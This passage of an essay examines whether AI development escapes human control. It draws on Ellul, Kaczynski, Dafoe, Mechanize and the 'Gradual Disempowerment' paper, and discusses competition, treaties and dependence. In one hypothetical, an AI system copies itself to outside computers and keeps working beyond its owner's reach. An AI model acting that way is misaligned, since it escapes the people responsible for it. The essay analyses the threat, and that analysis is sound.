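Joy treated the passage as a case of unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria that followed the overuse of antibiotics. His own greatest fear, however, was self-replication, which has little to do with dependence on machines. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or microscopic robot could copy itself, and a small group might release one with only the right knowledge. Joy also rejected the idea that nobody can control technology's direction. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to limit research into the most dangerous technologies, and noted that the United States had already given up biological weapons unilaterally. His essay quotes Thoreau and Nietzsche but does not mention Ellul.

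Many people in computing encountered Kaczynski's ideas through Joy. *Man and Machine* (2013), a paper on trust in AI, quotes the sentence about letting machines make more decisions and credits it to Joy's "now famous article".

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, accepted more of the theory than Joy had. He first set out his view in The Technium's *The Unabomber Was Right*, an essay on his own website that Boing Boing (2009) recommended in February of that year, and then in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). Kelly calls the whole of technology the "technium" and thinks it behaves rather like an organism. He credits Kaczynski with seeing this, and says in the book, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants*, that the manifesto makes the case for the technium's autonomy "often better than I can". He also found the passage on dependence hard to dispute, since computers already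 flew aircraft and managed electrical grids. But his quotation is slightly misleading because he runs it straight on into paragraph 159, on why the public will not resist, where Kaczynski was writing about psychological and biological control of behaviour, not about machines that make decisions.

Kelly rejects the claim that technology takes freedom away. He argues that Kaczynski could hoe his potatoes whenever he liked but had little else to choose from, and that billions of people have left huts like his for cities. He adds that Kaczynski bought much of his food and equipment in shops, and that a collapse would kill billions. These are good arguments against going back, but they don't show that anyone controls how technology develops. Someone who leaves a village for the city has more choices than before, but no more say over what the city becomes. Kelly partly concedes this when he agrees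 that technologies that start as optional can become compulsory.

Kelly's book never names Ellul, but Doug Hill points out in The Society Pages that it credits Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* as a key influence, and Winner discusses Ellul on dozens of pages. Ellul's ideas therefore reached Kelly through both Winner and Kaczynski.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought the passage into the technical literature on AI safety. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can never fully control an advanced AI. In one proof, he imagines giving a machine the order "Disobey!", which it cannot obey without disobeying. This shows that no machine can carry out every conceivable order, including contradictory ones, but it has little bearing on ordinary orders. He quotes the paragraph on dependence in a separate discussion of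 what would happen if researchers built a superintelligent machine that shared human values. He gives it in full, after mentioning the murders, and uses it to argue that even a helpful machine might leave people unable to run their own affairs. He later compares these people to babies, who are well cared for by their parents but not in control.

Yampolskiy uses the paragraph fairly, since Kaczynski had not assumed hostile machines. But he leaves out the elite and takes nothing from Kaczynski's programme. He recommends more safety research, a way of undoing bad decisions, and perhaps moratoriums or partial bans. His 326 references include Kaczynski but not Ellul. Kaczynski did not invent the worry about depending on machines, so a modern author who fears dependence on AI need not have got the idea from him, still less from Ellul. Yampolskiy also quotes Isaac Asimov, who asked in 1979 whether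 people would come to depend on their machines "witlessly". In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a writer claims that humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost all its machines.

### Competition in place of efficiency

Kaczynski rebuilt his theory in prison. The first chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) argues that no society can rationally control its own development, meaning that it cannot choose a long-term direction and follow it. He says a society has too many interacting parts for anyone to predict its future, and small differences can have large effects. Even with perfect predictions, people would disagree about what they wanted, and conflict between rival groups would produce a result that none of them had chosen. A single ruler with complete power would not solve the problem, he argues, because somebody would still have to decide whose values the ruler should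 have, and the same problem would return with a successor when the ruler died.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can plan a whole civilization, but much weaker reasons to doubt that limited control is possible. Governments took lead out of petrol, for example, without having to predict the next century or agree about the good life.

The second chapter explains why, in Kaczynski's view, the uncontrolled process must end badly. The argument concerns self-propagating systems, which are groups or systems that tend to promote their own survival and growth. Nations, companies, churches and living organisms are all examples. Wherever there are enough resources, such systems arise and compete, and natural selection favours those that are best at surviving and spreading in the present, regardless of later consequences. Kaczynski imagines a forest divided among several small kingdoms. Kingdoms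 that clear more land can grow more food and raise larger armies, so they conquer those that spare their trees for the future before the latter can benefit from their restraint. The reckless kingdoms therefore take over the region, cut down the forest, and collapse together.

Kaczynski argues that slow transport and communication once limited the damage, because no system could operate over more than part of the earth and others survived when it fell. Modern transport and communication have removed this limit. Selection now tends to concentrate power in a few global systems, and smaller systems within these come to depend on them. The few must keep competing for immediate advantage, with technology strong enough to damage the whole planet, and he concludes that they will destroy all complex life. This conclusion is doubtful even if the earlier steps hold, because a disaster that ruined the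 competitors would also ruin their ability to do further damage. It also departs from the manifesto, which allowed that the system might survive and run smoothly with human beings as its domestic animals.

In Kaczynski's new theory, competition plays the role that efficiency played in Ellul's. Ellul has people compare methods and adopt the better one, but Kaczynski's theory doesn't require this, because groups with the weaker method disappear or fall under the control of others. The two theories can also favour different methods. Cutting down a whole forest is a very inefficient way to use it over a century, but it wins the next war. The new theory better answers the complaint that Ellul had turned technique into a Frankenstein's monster, since selection needs no will. Kaczynski still reaches Ellul's conclusion, but the cause he gives is close to Robert Theobald's, except that Kaczynski thinks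 people can never remove the competitive pressures.

The theory supplies a reason, missing in 1995, why people will not keep the ability to do without their machines. Keeping it takes resources, so those who do will lose to those who don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives much the same explanation. It says companies replace human managers with AI "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take charge again. It also says governments cannot remove AI from their armed forces, because a force without it would be outmatched. The close resemblance is not evidence that the argument came from Kaczynski, since anyone who starts from competition could arrive at it.

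Kaczynski also used the theory to answer his readers. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, an extract from the second chapter, Kaczynski (2016) accuses Kurzweil and other "techies" of treating highly speculative ideas as near certainties. He also quotes Kelly's description of a universe waiting for life and the technium to fill it. Many of these writers expect to live forever. Kaczynski replies that competing systems look after people only while people are useful to them, and that machines more intelligent than humans would make everyone useless, including the techies. His earlier distinction between machines taking control and an elite keeping it matters much less here, because an elite that spent resources on useless people would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

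The most serious objection to this argument is that competition can also select for cooperation and regulation. The cells in a human body mostly do not compete with one another, and when they start to, the body develops cancer. Nations that could enforce contracts and keep the peace at home have often beaten nations that could not. Kaczynski accepted in the manifesto that large organizations both cooperate and compete. Joy's essay quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that robot industries in a completely free market would price humans out of existence, but added that governments could tax those industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

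Japan was a real case of the forest kingdoms. Its warring lords and growing cities used up much of the country's timber. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the wars in the early seventeenth century, they and the lords restricted felling, and people later planted trees on a large scale. The lords remained rivals, but none of them could conquer a neighbour who spared his trees. Kaczynski could answer that the shoguns had also shut out most foreign competition, and that American warships ended this in 1853. No one has authority over the great powers as the shogun had over the lords. Selection produced well-regulated bodies by acting on many of them, and it cannot produce a well-regulated world in the same way because there is only one.

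That is his best reply, but people can see a danger coming and change the terms of competition without waiting for selection. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. This gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every country did. It helped that industry could develop affordable substitutes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, one of Joy's examples, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Rivals can hold each other to a limit, but only if they can detect cheating and penalize it enough to outweigh the gains.

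## Does AI development escape human control?

People who warn of losing control of AI may mean losing control of its development or of the systems themselves. In the first case, no person or institution can stop or redirect the building of AI, whether or not the systems obey their users. In the second, the systems act against the people responsible for them or beyond those people's reach.

Controlling AI systems is a different problem from controlling AI development. Suppose ten rival companies each tell an obedient AI to build a stronger successor, because the others are doing the same. All ten systems are under control, but nobody can stop the race. Now suppose that one government owns the only AI laboratory in the world, and one of its systems copies itself to outside computers and keeps working there. The government can still stop development by closing the laboratory, but it no longer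 controls the copy. Ellul's thesis bears on the control of development, and research that made every system obedient would not stop the race between the ten companies.

An argument that AI development is autonomous in Ellul's sense needs four premises:

1. A developer who holds back loses ground to those who do not.
2. No authority can bind all the developers.
3. Nobody can separate the useful parts of AI from the harmful parts.
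4. People come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot reverse course.

If developers who hold back fall behind their competitors, and no authority can suspend the competition, then nobody can stop AI development today. If the dangerous part of AI also can't be separated from the rest, nobody could stop that part alone. And if society comes to depend on AI, the loss of control would be permanent.

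### Does holding back cost a developer its place?

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published an account of why competition puts those who show restraint at a disadvantage. Scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as an insult. Historians who looked closely at an invention found people arguing and choosing, not technology acting by itself. Dafoe thought that whether technology appears to act by itself depends on the scale of study, because people who study centuries instead of workshops find long trends that nobody chose. He compared determinists to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon before anyone can explain why, and he proposed military and economic competition as the missing explanation.

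He explained the mechanism in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. Many groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage. The others must then adopt it or lose their resources to that group. In his words, technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The pressure can work without a war or a bankruptcy, because people anticipate the contest. Governments act on defeats they imagine, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

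Dafoe uses Ellul's phrase "la technique" for whatever works best under competition. He names Ellul, Mumford and Winner as writers who treated technology as an agent, which is unfair to Winner, who regarded such talk as a symptom that needed explaining. Dafoe's own theory closely resembles Kaczynski's account of self-propagating systems, but Dafoe published first, and the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing. He is also more cautious than Kaczynski, since he thinks military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, which leaves more room for choice.

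Dafoe's main example is Tokugawa Japan. The shoguns who restricted logging also brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American warships and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted any shelling to stop. Within decades Japan had industrialized. Dafoe goes too far when he says that the Japanese had forgotten how to make firearms, since villagers kept matchlocks to protect their crops. But they had stopped improving them, and because of this, after more than two hundred years, Japan could no longer stay closed to foreigners.

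A second example is Britain, whose local power stations suited its tradition of local government until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates this to the Second World War. But in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid, so peacetime economics explain much of the change. Both cases support the claim that those who hold back lose ground, but they don't show how quickly.

AI companies act as if AI development escapes human control very quickly. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had promised since 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organizers of a public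 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision against it.

Anthropic changed its promise because it expected to fall behind competitors, so the decision shows only that a leading developer believes restraint puts it at a disadvantage. A company also has an obvious interest in believing this. But if every developer believes it, they will all race whether or not it is true. The premise that restraint makes a developer fall behind is very plausible for a company that stops for years, but much less so for one that delays a release by a few weeks to finish its tests.

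### Can any authority bind them all?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a bold case that the course of technology is inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. Their examples include Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and the rival claims to the telephone that reached the patent office on the same day. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids and tax officials, despite having had no contact for over ten thousand years. They conclude that "there is often only one efficient method of solving problems". This is close to Ellul's argument, but they mention neither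 him nor Kaczynski. They welcome the outcome, because they expect full automation to bring great wealth and cures that extend billions of lives.

Simultaneous inventions show that one inventor cannot suppress a discovery by keeping quiet about it, but governments acting together might still be able to forbid something everyone knows how to make. Barnett and colleagues offer a useful rule for when this can work. People can give up a technology if a substitute is nearly as good, as with nuclear power, or if the benefits would take generations to arrive, as with human cloning. They cannot give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons.

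Nuclear weapons are a poor example of failed control. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But none of the great powers has given them up. If AI followed this pattern, a few governments could exclude newcomers but would keep competing with one another.

The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed within about five years because the software spread over the internet. A finished AI model is also a file that people can copy, but training a leading model takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find. Barnett and colleagues themselves estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. If the supply of chips determines when a model can appear, governments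 that control the chips have some control over development. They would have to keep tightening the limit, though, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips.

People who want to halt AI by treaty have to assume that some authority can bind its developers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. The institute nevertheless thinks "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper, called for an international ban with monitoring of AI chips in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are far more pessimistic than Mechanize about controlling AI systems, but their proposal requires them to be more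 optimistic about controlling AI development.

Relations between the United States and China in late 2026 offer little encouragement. In September President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) presents this remark as the AI race in its most blatant form. That month the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders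 had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this.

These measures mostly concern control over AI systems. Neither country agreed to build less, and both could keep every system under control while competing as hard as before. The talks could still lead to limits on development. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 didn't limit weapons either, but the two governments agreed to cap their missiles in 1972. AI could change a great deal during a similar nine-year delay, though.

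No authority now binds all AI developers, but that doesn't prove that none could. In a reply to Mechanize, Kulveit, an AI risk researcher, objects that complete determinism leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. This is a fair logical point, but it doesn't explain how humanity would improve. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago makes the more modest claim that people can influence which technologies come first. Dafoe illustrates this with the seatbelt, which engineers could have invented before the car. He also gives a good reason for doubt, which is that someone has to see two workable paths before others in the market do, and then predict where each will lead.

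Even Barnett and colleagues grant that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This is a larger concession than they suggest. If governments can delay a dangerous system until engineers know how to make it safe, they have exercised important control over it, even if someone eventually builds it.

### Can people keep the good uses and drop the bad?

Ellul's monism implies that a technology's uses cannot be separated from one another. Face recognition is a fairly clear case against him. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect measurements of a person's face, and it lets people sue. Google sold its Nest cameras there without the familiar-face recognition it offered in other states. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a search engine from billions of online photographs, settled a suit under the same law by agreeing to stop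 selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. It continued selling to police forces outside Illinois. The law separated some uses of face recognition from others, though people may think it drew the line in the wrong place.

Meta let people download its Llama models under a licence that forbade military use, but the licence did not prevent it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it could not take the files back. Within days it had opened Llama to American defence agencies, so competition had also weakened the rule.

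The Illinois law worked because a company that sold a forbidden use was easy to find and sue. Such rules are much weaker when anyone can copy a general ability and adapt it in private. An AI can also use the same skill to find security flaws for a program's owner or for a thief, so a rule can at most limit who has access to it.

Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, applies Mumford's theory to a less obvious case, AI scribes, which record and summarize conversations between doctors and patients. He fears that they will erode doctors' skill and narrow their attention to what a system can record. He thinks technology intrinsically tends to do this, but he also says that the result depends on whether doctors use the time they save to spend longer with each patient or to see more patients. A hospital could settle that with a rule on appointment length, so the harm he describes is at least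 partly separable from the technology. But a hospital short of money and facing competition might not want such a rule.

### Could people turn back later?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how dependence could become irreversible. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Most people therefore have money because their work is useful, and businesses make what those people want to buy.

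The process starts when AI does more of the work, and does it better or more cheaply. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so those skills decline before AI replaces them. As wages shrink, businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion.

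In the milder outcome, people stay rich through investments or public payments but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Neither outcome requires an AI to disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares the people in its worst case to "cattle in an industrial farm". The image resembles the contented domestic animals in Kaczynski's manifesto, but the paper draws on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz and the sociologist Charles Tilly for its main steps. It also improves on Kaczynski's argument. He thought people could not turn the machines off because they could not manage without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people might know how to manage without the machines but have lost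 the bargaining power to insist on doing so.

Oil states offer a partial test of whether a government will keep serving people whose labour it doesn't need. Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil and taxes its citizens very little, and they have much less say than voters in most rich democracies. Norway also became rich from oil but remained fully democratic, and it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. This suggests that a government can go on serving such people, provided they secure their rights first. The test is only partial because both countries still need human soldiers and officials.

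*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on what AI will be able to do and how much people will let it do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Because AI has progressed so fast, that assumption is reasonable for its capabilities, but it is more doubtful for its adoption.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI discovers drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that adoption in some fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. *The missing quadrant* calls the belief that superintelligence will overcome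 such obstacles "technological determinism", and notes that some of the industry's fiercest critics share that belief.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people will have time to notice their growing dependence on AI and change course. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They therefore think people can control mainly how society adopts AI, and they leave open whether anyone can stop companies from building it. Clinical trials slow adoption because the law requires them. Without such a law, a cautious company has little protection from a rival that hands more decisions to AI.

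A person can also refuse to use AI. East (2026), in *You Don't Have to Use AI*, defends this choice and recalls C. S. Lewis's complaint about communists who told him to help the revolution because it was bound to come. Lewis's complaint also applies to Mechanize, whose founders end their essay by recruiting engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". An outcome's being inevitable is not a reason to help bring it about. But refusing to use AI doesn't slow its development unless very many people do it, and refusing may become harder over time. Kaczynski's example of the car is a fair warning, because people were at first free to do without cars but later came to need them.

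### Ellul's and Mumford's new readers

Writers who apply Ellul or Mumford directly to AI often give less weight to competition than Dafoe does. McGlynn (2026), in *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, uses Mumford to explain why Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the future of AI a "promised land". Mumford thought that modern people had a nearly religious faith that better technology makes life better. Believers credit technology with the benefits and blame the harms on misuse, which McGlynn compares to theologians' efforts to clear God of responsibility for evil. If faith drives AI development, people could stop it by losing their faith. If Dafoe is right about competition, that would probably not be enough, because a government of sceptics would still have to worry about rival states.

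Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI the core of a "technofascist megamachine". The word "megamachine" recalls Mumford, but Griziotti builds his theory on the philosophers Karen Barad and Gilbert Simondon. He asks who builds AI and in whose interests, and his examples include Israeli targeting software and the American contractor Palantir. On this view, much of the AI that people describe as out of control is actually controlled by someone else. That is often true of how armies and companies use AI, but it does not show that any of them could stop the others from building more.

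Seron and Fynes, who base their criticism of AI sign-language translation on Ellul, trace the demand for efficiency to what Marx called the accumulation of capital. This reverses Ellul's view of the relation between technique and the economy. Their version is easier to defend because they identify people who gain from the process, but it leaves out much of what Ellul meant by autonomy.

Patrick Chastenet, a political scientist and friend of Ellul, stays closer to Ellul's views. In *Jacques Ellul*, a review of two books that Chastenet edited, Caraco (2026) considers AI a perfect fit for Ellul's definition of technique. He reports that Chastenet, like Ellul, wants people to stop treating AI as sacred, and that he opposes those who present it as inevitable. Mechanize's founders, who do not cite Ellul, have thus taken up the part of his thesis that his own followers resist. Caraco adds that Ellul's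 thought lends itself more to individual than to collective action. It therefore offers little guidance to governments trying to agree on a limit to AI.
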